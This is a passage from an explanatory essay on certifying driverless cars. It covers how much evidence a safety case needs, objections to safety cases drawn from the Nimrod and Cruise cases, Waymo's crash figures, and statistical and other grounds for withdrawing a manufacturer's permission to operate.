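Dividing driving conditions into smaller contexts also increases the total evidence needed. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 100, a manufacturer needs 299 closures without a failure. If the regulator separates day from night, dry roads from wet ones and cones from solid barriers, there are eight contexts. Each needs its own 299 closures, for a total of 2,392. To be 95% confident about all eight together, the manufacturer needs about 505 closures in each, or about 4,040 in total. The regulator could combine similar contexts, but it would have to judge which differences matter.

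The UN rules share some features of dynamic certification, since a safety case applies within a stated ODD and monitoring continues after approval. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

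### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and examine contrary evidence less carefully.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

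Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's was badly done, and that a good one states its reasoning openly enough for others to attack it. An assessor who tries to refute each claim provides some protection. To test the claim about closed lanes, the assessor might put out a crooked row of cones with one missing and the sign facing the wrong way. This works only if the assessor has enough time, skill and independence. Under the 1958 Agreement, a manufacturer can also choose which member country's authority to approach, which gives it a reason to avoid the most demanding one.

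Regulators also depend on the manufacturer for most of their data. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report on its San Francisco crash. The report left out that the car had dragged the woman. Stored data and audits make concealment harder, but regulators still benefit from evidence that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

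The objection about who bears the risk is harder to answer. Monitoring driverless cars in service means that some faults will first appear near people such as road workers, who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take the risk. Regulators can reduce the danger by starting with low speeds, simple places and small fleets, but they can't remove it.

Defenders reply that neither test miles nor lists of scenarios can provide an exhaustive test before release, and that waiting also leads to deaths. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. At the rate Waymo was driving in early 2026, a six-month suspension in its four older cities would mean about 285 more injury crashes if human drivers replaced every mile.

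This is a strong argument against suspending a service with a good record. It is much weaker for a new system, because early release helps only if the system is safer than human drivers, and the regulator doesn't yet know whether it is. The argument also doesn't apply to Waymo's freeway driving, which the crash comparison leaves out.

### Reasons to withdraw permission

Regulators could act and manufacturers could plan more easily if manufacturers stated in advance, in each safety case, what would prove it wrong. For some claims, this can be a number. Suppose a manufacturer claims its cars enter no more than one closed lane in 1,000, and the fleet passes 10,000 closures in a month. At that rate, the fleet would enter about ten. A fleet that exactly meets the claim would enter 16 or more in less than 5% of months, so 16 entries would be a reason to act.

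If the regulator applies such a threshold every month, even a fleet that exactly meets the claim has about a 45% chance of crossing it at least once in a year. A single badly marked closure could also account for all 16 entries. The regulator might therefore demand an explanation after the first crossing and restrict the service if the explanation is inadequate.

Other reasons don't require a count:

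- One event contradicts the argument of the safety case. The Cruise car moved off with a person underneath it, which no acceptable rate could excuse.
- The failure returns after a correction, which suggests that the manufacturer has not understood its cause.
- The manufacturer withholds or misreports data, so that the remaining evidence is no longer reliable.
- The software or the surroundings change in a way that the evidence doesn't cover.

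A crash alone is not always such a reason. If the safety case predicted a small number of minor collisions and fewer are observed, its argument still holds. But a car that repeatedly enters closed lanes can lose its permission before it hits anyone, as California decided in November.

The withdrawal should be as narrow as the evidence allows. A fault in recognising cones on freeways may not affect city driving, but a false report casts doubt on everything the manufacturer has submitted. To regain permission, the manufacturer should have to explain the cause and test the correction in situations other than those that revealed the fault.

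Under the 1958 Agreement, a car may fail in a country other than the one that approved it. In January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether the powers the draft gives approval authorities also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that only the authority that granted the approval has those powers.
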